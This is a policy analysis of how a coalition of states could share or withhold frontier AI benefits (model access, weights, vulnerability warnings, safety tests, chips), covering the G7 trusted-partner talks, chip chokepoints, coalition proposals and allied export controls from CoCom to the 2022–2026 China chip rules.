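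### The "trusted partners" talks at Evian

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the order was in force. Andrea Renda, research director at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" at the different treatment of non-American users.

Delegates raised the matter with Lutnick at the opening dinner. They discussed letting a limited number of "trusted partners" use the models despite the ban, according to diplomats quoted in Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026). One diplomat said the partners could be countries or companies. If countries qualified, G7 membership might carry an exclusive AI benefit for the first time. If only companies qualified, Washington would choose users one by one, and allied governments would gain no right they could rely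 on.

At the G7, President Macron of France said he expected progress on broadening access within weeks. He argued that wider access also served American interests, because nobody would buy American AI that might be shut off at any moment (Stargardter, 2026, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*). The joint statement promised closer coordination and assigned officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

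Since then the idea has developed mainly as an American programme for companies. In July, sources told CNBC that the administration had begun deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models, a choice previously made by developers. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) records that a White House official disputed part of this account and said that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. By September a "trusted partner" programme was giving selected companies early access, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found that outsiders did not understand how it worked. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had not published the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August.

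Even Britain, which tests many American models before release, could not take access for granted. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the UK's AI Security Institute until American officials had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not receive Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, which only American organisations could use. In October Reuters' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) cited a Telegraph report that Washington had dropped the request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But he also told reporters that a country relying on someone else's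 technology should be realistic about how long any arrangement will last, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

No G7 government appears to have announced a trusted-partner scheme for countries by the end of November. This makes model access a weaker incentive to join a club than it first seems, because a state would have to allow for the chance of losing access and the cost of keeping a substitute ready.

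### Model weights and the length of a lead

A developer can withhold a model's weights, its trained parameters, from outsiders only while the weights stay on guarded servers. If the weights are stolen or published, the developer can no longer exclude outsiders.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 put export controls on the weights of advanced models. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule was meant to open the most advanced American models and large clusters of chips to countries willing to accept security conditions. This was close to a club's bargain, but the Trump administration decided not to enforce the rule.

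Outsiders can also copy some of a closed model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had done this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. Those figures indicate the scale of the copying, but not how much the copiers' models improved.

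Other developers may catch up on their own. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to eight months in December 2025. Both estimates are now about a year old, and the lead in a particular skill can be longer than the average. Anthropic, for instance, still considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its test with Kimi K2.7 covered only the few vulnerabilities in the Amazon report.

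How long a club's lead lasts depends on which models outsiders can use. Suppose members get a new model one month before general release, and open-weight models match it six months after release. A state that can buy access is behind for one month, while a state that can use only open-weight models is behind for seven. Early access is therefore worth little to a friendly country with good commercial access and much more to a country under restrictions, which the club is less likely to admit.

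### Early warning of software flaws

Models that find software vulnerabilities can provide early warnings, which are valuable for only a short time. A flaw unknown to the software's maker leaves every user exposed. Someone who hears of it early can disconnect the affected system or watch it more closely until a patch is ready. Once the maker publishes the patch, anyone can install it, and the early warning has no further value.

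Model developers control much of this information. Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak, give selected organisations early access to models with strong cyber capabilities. In July the White House launched a clearinghouse where government and industry handle vulnerabilities that AI has found. These groups can exclude outsiders fairly easily, but a leak is dangerous because attackers could use the same information.

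That danger is a reason to keep the first group small while the maker prepares a fix, but a poor reason to keep allies out for long, because banks in different countries often use the same software and send each other payments. If a thief breaks into a bank in Milan through an old flaw, a bank in New York may lose money even though its own systems are up to date. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen similarly argued at Evian for European access because American and European financial systems are interconnected. At the time, no European bank had access to Mythos.

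### Safety-test methods and results

Safety knowledge includes methods for finding dangerous behaviour in models, test results for particular models, and instructions for getting past their safeguards. Developers and government institutes hold most of it. They can limit a confidential report to a few readers, but researchers publish many methods, and people take what they know to new jobs.

Withholding testing methods from outsiders can make members less safe. Suppose a developer outside the club has a 4 percent chance each year of releasing an open-weight model that gives attackers serious help, and a better test would cut this to 2 percent. Attackers could use the model against members too, so members who keep the test to themselves accept an extra 2 percentage points of risk each year that such a model is released.

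Sharing tests may also speed up a rival, because a test that reveals a model's weaknesses helps its developer improve it. Some findings would also help an attacker directly. The Amazon report, for example, warned Anthropic of a weakness and described how to exploit it. It therefore makes sense to share general methods widely but tell only the affected developer exactly how an attack works until it has a fix.

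The United States and China have considered sharing of this kind, even though China is the country that Washington most wants to keep away from advanced chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the two governments would discuss ways to warn each other of AI safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems. VOA reported at the time that an emergency mechanism for notifying each other of serious incidents was not yet working.

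### Investment and market access

Investment is a private good, since money spent on a data centre in one country cannot also build one elsewhere. Companies, banks and state funds control it, and governments can steer it with guarantees or block it by screening deals. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that the signatories of the November declaration agreed to explore economic hubs that would attract investment in AI-related industries. But an excluded state may find another lender, and the threat to withhold investment weakens once the data centre is built.

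Market access works more like the GATT's tariff cuts. A government controls its own border and purchases, and outsiders cannot copy the right to sell in a large market. They can sometimes route goods through a member country, but customs officers have long experience catching this. The advantage can last for decades, as long as members accept the higher prices that come with excluding suppliers.

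American suppliers also need foreign markets, which gives their customers some leverage. After the Anthropic order, some European lawmakers described Washington's power to shut off access as a "kill switch" and called for Europe to secure its own AI. The European Commission had already proposed laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies. Each interruption makes European substitutes easier to justify, and if they succeeded, later threats to cut off access would be less effective.

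| Benefit | Who controls it | How exclusion works | How it leaks | How long the advantage lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Chip firms; US and allied governments | Export licences and sales caps | Smuggling through third countries | Probably years, until outsiders make comparable chips |
| Rented compute | Data centre operators; governments that license their chips | Customer checks and closed accounts | Subsidiaries and hidden end users | As long as the provider refuses service |
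| Closed models | Developers; increasingly the US government | Approved lists and account blocks | False accounts and distillation | Months |
| Model weights | Developers | Guarded servers | Theft or publication | Until a leak, or until open-weight models catch up |
| Warnings of software flaws | Developers, software makers and governments | Small circles of recipients | Careless sharing and published repairs | Usually days to months |
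| Safety-test methods and results | Developers and government institutes | Confidential reports | Publications and staff who move | Short for methods, longer for attack details |
| Investment | Companies, banks and state funds | Screening and conditional finance | Other lenders | Until the investor has built the project |
| Market access | Governments | Tariffs, product rules and public purchasing | Goods routed through members | As long as members keep the barrier |

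### The case for sharing and the case against

Chips and market access are the hardest benefits to copy, but withholding them is expensive because members give up sales or pay higher prices. Withholding safety knowledge costs members little money, but it can put them in more danger. When a coalition decides which benefits to reserve, it therefore has to consider the harm to its own members as well as whether it can exclude outsiders.

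*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), by Dennis, Manning and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), distinguishes three things that rich AI countries could share: resources such as compute, access to AI systems, and the money AI earns. It identifies several motives for sharing: to support growth in poorer countries, to help those countries control their own technology, and to win partners for international agreements on AI.

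The last of these motives is the most relevant to a club, because a state that already gets useful models and compute from members needs a rival's offer less. Sharing money carries the smallest direct security risk, although a government could spend it on its own AI programme.

The security case against sharing is strongest for models that could help with cyberattacks or weapons. In June 2026, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. With each new recipient, there is another chance that a spy might steal the technology or an official might resell it. American officials also wanted time to secure their own systems before partners received new models. That is a reasonable argument for a delay of weeks if the models expose new flaws. It is a much weaker argument for excluding allied safety testers, who may find a problem that American testers have missed.

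Much of the disagreement is about whether members can take a benefit back. Members can stop a partner's access to a hosted model on the day they discover misuse, but they cannot recall weights, and recovering chips from an uncooperative government is almost as hard. Sharing hosted access first would let members learn how a partner behaves before they send anything they could not recover. However, the partner would remain dependent on the members' goodwill, and European governments objected to that dependence in June.

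## Which states a frontier AI coalition needs

A coalition can withhold only what its members control, so its founders have to decide which states are essential. That depends on whether they want to deny a technology to a rival, set a standard or limit frontier development.

### How purpose decides membership

To deny a technology to a rival, a coalition needs every state that could supply a substitute, because the rival needs only one willing seller. If two of the three countries that make a machine refuse to sell it, companies in the third can take over the lost sales. This is usually called backfilling.

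China can get advanced computing power by buying finished chips, making its own or renting chips abroad. The coalition needs to control one essential step on each of these routes, rather than every step of the supply chain. If the Netherlands refuses to sell chipmaking machines, Chinese plants will struggle to make advanced chips, but a Chinese company could still order them from TSMC in Taiwan. If Taiwan blocks those orders too, the company could rent chips in Malaysia.

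A coalition that wants to set a standard needs only a large enough share of the market. Suppose a developer makes $2 billion a year in profit worldwide, a tenth of it in member countries, and the coalition's safety tests would cost $50 million a year. Refusing the tests would cost the developer $200 million a year in profit, so it complies. It will probably sell the tested model everywhere, because maintaining two versions is expensive. But the standard won't affect developers that earn nothing in member countries, including some that publish their models for free.

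A coalition that wants to limit frontier development needs every state able to train a model above the limit, because a state that continues can overtake those that stop. The number of states needed depends on where the limit is set. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* uses a database of notable models to show that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used to train frontier models. A coalition that limited only the largest training runs might therefore need just those two states at first.

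A coalition that sets a lower limit on training compute needs many more members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that. An H100, a common Nvidia chip launched in 2022, can do roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, so about 290 of them could reach the limit in 100 days. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, about 59,000 times that number. Almost any country with a modest data centre could therefore break the rule.

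Better algorithms would add more countries to the list. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend of the operations needed to reach a given level of ability falling by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years about 11 chips could do the work of the original 290. Their draft therefore also restricts research on algorithms.

### The chokepoints

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the AI supply chain with nuclear technology. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

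ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Japanese and American companies make much of the other equipment, including tools that coat, etch and inspect silicon. Belfield points out that companies built this supply chain over decades at a cost of trillions of dollars, and that competitors have failed to break several near-monopolies, even though these earn high profit margins.

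A supplier that restricts exports can lose its leverage if buyers develop replacements, which is easier for simpler inputs. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) recounts that when Japan restricted exports of some chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by developing its own producers. Such chemicals are much easier to copy than a lithography machine.

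Fabrication depends most heavily on Taiwan. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. A Taiwanese news report, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), says that nearly all of these chips are also packaged in Taiwan. Packaging joins the processor and its memory into one unit, so a new fabrication plant in another country wouldn't by itself end the dependence on Taiwan. Samsung in South Korea also makes these chips, but far fewer than TSMC.

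South Korea matters more for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, supply it, and Micron of the United States is the third supplier. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip company, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that share could be around 1 percent by 2028. If South Korea left the coalition and sold memory freely to China, it would ease one of the main limits on Chinese chip production.

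American companies dominate chip design. Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided about 73 percent of the world's capacity for running AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps) in mid-2026, and Google's newest design provided about 14 percent, according to Epoch's estimates reported in the Russian article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Blackwell's share was only 50 percent by peak processing speed, which ignores differences in memory and in the links between chips. Google's share suggests that a rich company can design a good alternative to Nvidia's chips, but it would still need a plant to make it.

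A state that leaves the coalition can damage it by selling to the country it wants to exclude, and by no longer supplying its members. The times in the last column are rough estimates based on how long companies usually take to develop equipment, build plants and design chips.

| Step and main states | If a state sells freely to the excluded country | If it stops supplying members | Time to replace it |
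|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography and other equipment: Netherlands, Japan, United States | The excluded country can equip its own plants, but needs years to build them | Existing plants keep running until they need parts, but cannot expand | Ten years or more for the most advanced lithography; less for simpler tools |
| Advanced fabrication: Taiwan, South Korea | Companies in the excluded country can order advanced chips straight away | Losing Taiwan would stop most new AI chips; losing South Korea would do less harm | Five years or more for Taiwan |
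| High-bandwidth memory: South Korea, United States | The excluded country can make more AI chips of its own | AI chips run short, because the remaining supplier cannot expand quickly | Two to five years |
| Chip design: United States | The excluded country can buy the best designs | Members have to use other designs and adapt their software | Two to four years |

### Installed computing power

According to Epoch estimates reported by 何, the United States has received about 72 percent of the AI computing power supplied worldwide since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. China received about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. The American share is rising. It was between 60 and 63 percent in each year from 2022 to 2024, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investor newsletter.

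Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of this computing power worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Some of their data centres are abroad, so a host country can regulate chips that an American company owns. Epoch's ownership data leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, smuggled chips. Chinese developers may therefore use more computing power than China's share suggests.

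Forecasts of China's share of AI capacity differ widely. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) adds up announced plans and finds that AI data centres could use 48.5 gigawatts of power by 2030, with 35.3 gigawatts in the United States, 2.5 in China (about 5 percent) and 1.4 in the United Kingdom. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of computing power will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031, with Europe at around 5 percent. The lower figure counts only plans that companies have disclosed, so it is probably too low. On either forecast, the United States remains the only state that a coalition built around computing power could not replace.

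A state that leaves the coalition keeps its chips, but its share of world AI computing capacity soon shrinks if it can't get new ones. World capacity doubles about every seven months, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. A country that started with 10 percent and received no new chips would have 5 percent after seven months and 1.25 percent after 21. China's share would fall more slowly because it has a domestic supplier. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* finds that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI computing power. Withholding chips is therefore a much stronger threat against a country that makes no AI chips.

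### Taiwan, the Gulf states and China

Taiwan is essential to almost any plan to control chips, but most governments do not recognise it as a state and it has no seat at the United Nations. A small coalition can work with Taiwan despite this more easily than a universal body. Taiwan joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", which let members trade with it under common rules without recognising it. A coalition could also deal directly with TSMC. Belfield's proposed registry of advanced chips could start with reports from just six companies, including TSMC.

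Including Taiwan would be harder in an agreement that also included China, because Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and would object to Taiwan signing as an equal. But inspectors could hardly track new chips from the factory without Taiwanese cooperation. Reporting by companies might be the only arrangement both Beijing and Taipei would accept.

The Gulf states, chiefly Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, offer cheap energy and large state investment funds. These can speed up data centre construction, but they are not chokepoints, since other countries also have energy and money. If the Gulf states left, members could probably replace the lost sites and funding within a few years. Turning to China is also a weaker option for the Gulf states than it looks, because China has few advanced chips to spare.

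The Gulf states matter more if the coalition is trying to deny China rented computing power, because a Gulf data centre could serve Chinese customers. A coalition that limited training would also need them once they had enough chips to exceed the limit, but a safety standard could work without them.

China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths, which manufacturers use in electronics and industrial machinery. A coalition that excludes China still depends on it for these materials, and Beijing has already restricted some mineral exports. Other countries know how to refine them, but they need years to open mines and build plants, so China's leverage is greatest at the start of a dispute. But producing a raw material doesn't always give a country control. Liu notes that China is the largest source of raw silicon, yet Germany and South Korea purified about 69 percent of the silicon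 that China used.

### A core of democracies

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of like-minded democracies in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It would later admit other countries that met its standards, ideally until it included the whole world. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate safety rules, defend one another against AI attacks and reject the use of AI for repression.

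Amodei argues that advanced AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power. He compares a country three years behind to an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He therefore wants democracies to secure their lead first, then use it to attract other countries. His company, Anthropic, would benefit commercially from tighter limits on its Chinese competitors, though that does not make the argument wrong.

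The strongest objection is that harm from accidents and misuse crosses the coalition's borders. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Toda Peace Institute, 2026), Ryan points out that a biological weapon designed with an AI model's help would threaten people whether or not their government was a member. Ryan adds that members cannot easily check what happens in countries they exclude, and that those countries have little reason to accept rules they did not help write. In the nuclear age, states formed alliances, but they also created a treaty and an inspection agency that included rivals.

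Supporters of a small coalition can reply that it would act sooner. Ryan himself recalls that governments spent a decade negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention before the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Because five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, rules for American developers alone would cover much of the danger at its source. That is a good reason to start with a small group, but the rules would still not apply to Chinese developers.

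By September, Amodei had given China a larger role. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for democracies to coordinate a slower pace of development and also to seek agreement with authoritarian governments, and said these steps need not happen strictly in order. He still wanted to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times accused him of trying to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Amodei would ask China to let others verify its compliance without offering to lift the chip controls in return.

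### A core of chip-producing allies

Belfield's plan sets out more clearly how excluded states could regain access. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would set safety and security rules and check that states followed them. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, producers would refuse to export large numbers of the best chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. A state that later complied could buy them again. Belfield also proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to train frontier models.

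The Secure Chips Agreement would need only five active members: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Belfield expects the agency to begin without China, but argues that the agreement would at least let China regain access by giving verifiable assurances. Buyers would have a lasting reason to comply because chips go out of date quickly, which makes them hard to stockpile.

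The main weakness is that a few suppliers would decide who could have a technology they also use themselves. Belfield acknowledges that critics make a similar complaint about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent the limits. The American order that cut off allies' access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 makes the complaint more serious. A government considering inspections would want to know that Washington could not stop its chip supply even if it accepted them.

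Events have also weakened Belfield's assumption that chip smuggling is small. He wrote in 2024 that most assessments supported this, but in September 2026 Epoch AI reported trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips smuggled into China through Malaysia. His judgement that China was "years if not decades" from making its own substitutes has held up better, since Huawei's output is small.

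### A core of the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute want to stop developers from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built safely. Their November 2025 draft agreement would put the United States and China on an executive council, which could later add other powers. Member states would keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, in monitored facilities, and inspectors would check how the chips were used.

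They start with China because a halt has to apply everywhere. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Together, the two countries could offer other states security and access to permitted AI infrastructure, and use export controls or sanctions against those that refused to join.

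An agreement would be difficult because the United States and China would both have to give up the advantage they are competing for, and the United States would have to give up its lead. The paper concedes that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree. In September 2026 President Trump rejected even Amodei's milder call to slow down, as Alberto recounts. The talks between Washington and Beijing about safety warnings and testing methods require much less of either side.

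The draft suggests building up in stages, beginning with transparency measures. That might make an agreement easier to reach, but members could still defect. If members dismantled their chips and chip factories, a country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild. The draft instead lets existing chips keep running so that people can still use today's AI. If either power left, it could restart large training runs quickly, leaving the other little time to respond.

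## Allied chip export controls and the pressures on them

Belfield's plan depends on five chip producers refusing to sell to the same customers for years. Western governments maintained a similar embargo against the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994, and the controls on chip exports to China have led to many of the same disputes.

### CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. It had no treaty. Officials met in Paris, usually in secret, and each government enforced the committee's decisions under its own law.

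Members kept common lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods with military uses, and changed them only by unanimous agreement. A member that wanted to sell a listed machine to the Soviet Union had to ask the others for an exception, and any one of them could refuse. This veto reassured each government that companies in other member countries wouldn't take orders its own companies had turned down. Exceptions made the lists easier to accept, because a government could get an occasional sale approved without breaking the rules. In the late 1970s the United States asked for more exceptions than any other member.

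CoCom relied on each government to police its own exporters. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, shipped computer-controlled milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The machines could shape propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter. CoCom would not have allowed the sale, so the export papers described a simpler model.

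The main order was worth only about $17 million. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal wrote to CoCom in 1985, but Japanese officials accepted Toshiba Machine's denials, and the case became public only in 1987. Congress responded by barring Toshiba and Kongsberg from most federal contracts for three years. Experts still disagree about how much harm the sale did, because the Soviet navy had begun making its submarines quieter before the machines arrived.

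Allies also resisted American attempts to control their companies directly. In June 1982 President Reagan banned European companies from using American technology in equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban that November.

CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, began work in 1996 and now has 42 members, including Russia but not China. CoCom's consensus rule let any member block a sale. Wassenaar members each decide on their own sales, but adding an item to the group's control list requires consensus, so Russia can block new controls on chipmaking equipment. This is one reason the United States turned to a much smaller group when it wanted to restrict China.

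### The controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. The rules covered 11 types of equipment for which no foreign substitute existed, according to *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. According to the paper, the United States acted before its allies because Chinese companies were buying equipment as fast as they could, and because Washington wanted to show that it would bear costs itself before asking others to.

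The United States still needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation, because companies in both countries made other essential machines and could in time develop substitutes for the American ones. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish it. In March the Dutch and Japanese governments announced their own licensing rules. According to Hayakawa, Kimura and colleagues, Japan's rules took effect on 23 July, covered 22 types of manufacturing equipment and one type of inspection equipment, and focused on China only implicitly. The Dutch rules took effect in September.

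| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China |
| January 2023 | The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reach an unpublished understanding |
| July and September 2023 | Japan, then the Netherlands, begin requiring licences for advanced equipment |
| October 2023 | The United States adds chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the 2022 limits |
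| September 2024 | The Netherlands takes over licensing of two older ASML machines from the United States |
| December 2024 | The United States restricts high-bandwidth memory and extends its law to more foreign-made equipment, but exempts the Netherlands and Japan |
| September to November 2025 | The United States extends its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies, then suspends the change |
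| January 2026 | The United States begins considering sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case |
| November 2026 | The United States requires licences for chips in foreign data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power |

No joint body oversees these rules. The Netherlands and the United States cannot veto each other's sales, although they could in CoCom. Each government can tighten or relax its own controls without asking the others.

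### How the rules stop a machine

ASML builds the NXT:2000i in the Dutch town of Veldhoven. The machine prints circuits by shining deep ultraviolet light through a thin layer of water, a technique called immersion lithography. Suppose SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, orders one for a plant that makes AI chips.

ASML needs a licence from the Dutch government to export this model, which has been on the Dutch control list since 2023. Officials consider what the machine can do, where it is going and who will use it. They would almost certainly refuse a licence for an advanced Chinese chip plant.

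Even if the Dutch government allowed the sale, the United States might be able to block it. One way is the Entity List, which names buyers instead of goods. It has included Huawei since 2019, SMIC since 2020 and the memory maker YMTC since 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. Anyone sending these companies goods covered by American export law needs a licence from the US Commerce Department.

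A listed company can try to get around this by buying through a subsidiary with a different name. BIS issued a rule to cover such affiliates in September 2025 but suspended it that November. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) explains that the United States agreed to the suspension in return for China suspending its limits on rare earth exports.

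American export law can apply to a Dutch machine in two ways. It may apply if American parts make up a large enough share of the machine's value, usually 25 percent. Otherwise, the machine may fall under the foreign direct product rule, which covers some foreign goods made with American technology or software, or containing parts made that way. ASML's NXT:2000i contains chips, and almost every chip factory uses some American equipment, so in the rule's broadest form a single chip could bring the whole machine under American law. If ASML shipped the machine without an American licence, it could face fines and lose access to American parts, such as the lasers from San Diego used in its deep ultraviolet machines.

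The United States has not yet fully used this power. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted machines shipped from the Netherlands, Japan and about 30 other countries. BIS expected the main producers among them to run comparable controls.

If SMIC had received the machine before the controls began, it would still need spare parts, software updates and visits from ASML's engineers. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* points out that the Netherlands and Japan let their companies service machines in Chinese plants, even models they would no longer allow to be sold there. American toolmakers cannot service equipment in China's advanced plants. Refusing service would reduce Chinese production sooner than refusing new machines, because it would affect plants that are already running.

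### Why each supplier is tempted to sell

A simple game shows why allies need some assurance about one another's export controls. Two countries, A and B, make similar machines, and each must decide whether to control exports to a rival. The figures are invented and show gains or losses in billions of dollars a year, compared with both countries selling freely.

- Controlling exports costs a country 4 in lost sales.
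- If only one country controls, the other gains 3 by backfilling the lost sales.
- If both control, the rival falls behind, and each country gains security worth 6. If only one does, the rival gets its machines anyway and neither country is any safer.

| | B controls | B sells |
|---|---|---|
| **A controls** | A gains 2, B gains 2 | A loses 4, B gains 3 |
| **A sells** | A gains 3, B loses 4 | Both get 0 |

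If B restricts chip exports, A gains 2 by also restricting them but 3 by selling. If B sells, A loses 4 by restricting exports but loses nothing by selling. A therefore does better by selling whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both sell and end up with 0, although each would have gained 2 if both had restricted exports.

The United States can change this result in several ways. It could give each country a benefit of 2 for controlling its exports, perhaps through subsidies or exemptions. It could use the foreign direct product rule to impose a penalty of 5 on a country that sells. Or it could share intelligence that persuades both countries the threat is more serious, so that they value the added security at 8 instead of 6.

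| Change | If the other controls: control or sell | If the other sells: control or sell | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 or 3 | −4 or 0 | Both sell |
| Payment of 2 for controlling | 4 or 3 | −2 or 0 | Both control if each trusts the other; otherwise both sell |
| Penalty of 5 for selling | 2 or −2 | −4 or −5 | Both control |
| Security worth 8 | 4 or 3 | −4 or 0 | Both control if each trusts the other; otherwise both sell |

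The penalty is the only method that works without trust, which helps explain its appeal in Washington. But it leaves a country worse off for selling even when restricting sales would achieve nothing, so an ally has good reason to resent it and to replace the American parts in its products. The other two methods work only if each country believes the other will hold back. CoCom's veto provided some of that assurance, and the current coalition has no comparable mechanism.

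Backfilling is much harder when countries make different machines. No Japanese company can replace ASML's most advanced lithography machines, so the Netherlands can refuse to sell them without worrying that Japan will take the orders. The risk of backfilling is greater for equipment that etches, coats or cleans silicon, because several countries make it. Monthly trade data show some backfilling. When the United States restricted particular kinds of chipmaking equipment, exports of the same products from the EU and Japan rose.

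### The Dutch and Japanese toolmakers

The Netherlands has barred ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X describes how this happened in *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*. One of the machines was due to go to a Chinese customer, but it contained too little American content for the US to block the sale. Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, and American officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed, and ASML never shipped the machine.

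The Netherlands was slower to restrict the older deep ultraviolet machines, and Chinese companies used the time to stock up. These companies accounted for about 15 percent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 percent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. It cites an estimate that Chinese plants now have at least 340 of these machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. Many of the machines make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, so not all of this buying was a way around the controls. But when a coalition announces restrictions months before they take effect, it gives the target time to buy.

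Japan's position is harder in one respect, because its largest toolmaker, Tokyo Electron, gets a bigger share of its revenue from China than ASML does and competes directly with the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research. If Japan tightens its rules and the United States doesn't, the American companies could take Tokyo Electron's customers. At present Tokyo Electron has the advantage, because it can still service machines in advanced Chinese plants and the American companies can't. They therefore have a commercial reason, besides any security concerns, to want Japan to adopt the same rules.

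### Waivers for South Korean factories

South Korea's two big memory makers need American permission to equip their factories in China. Samsung makes 40 percent of its NAND flash memory, which keeps data without power, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes 40 percent of its DRAM, a computer's working memory, in Wuxi and 30 percent of its NAND in Dalian, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*. If the American controls had applied in full, they would have damaged an ally's companies as well as China's.

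In 2023 the Commerce Department let Samsung and SK Hynix bring some American equipment into their plants in China without individual licences. It withdrew the arrangement in 2025 and later gave them a licence for 2026 only. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security also said in 2025 that it did not intend to license upgrades or expansion at foreign chipmakers' plants in China. Samsung and SK Hynix have confirmed that they are upgrading their plants in close consultation with Washington. But The Straits Times' *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips* reports that it is unclear how far American officials have licensed the equipment.

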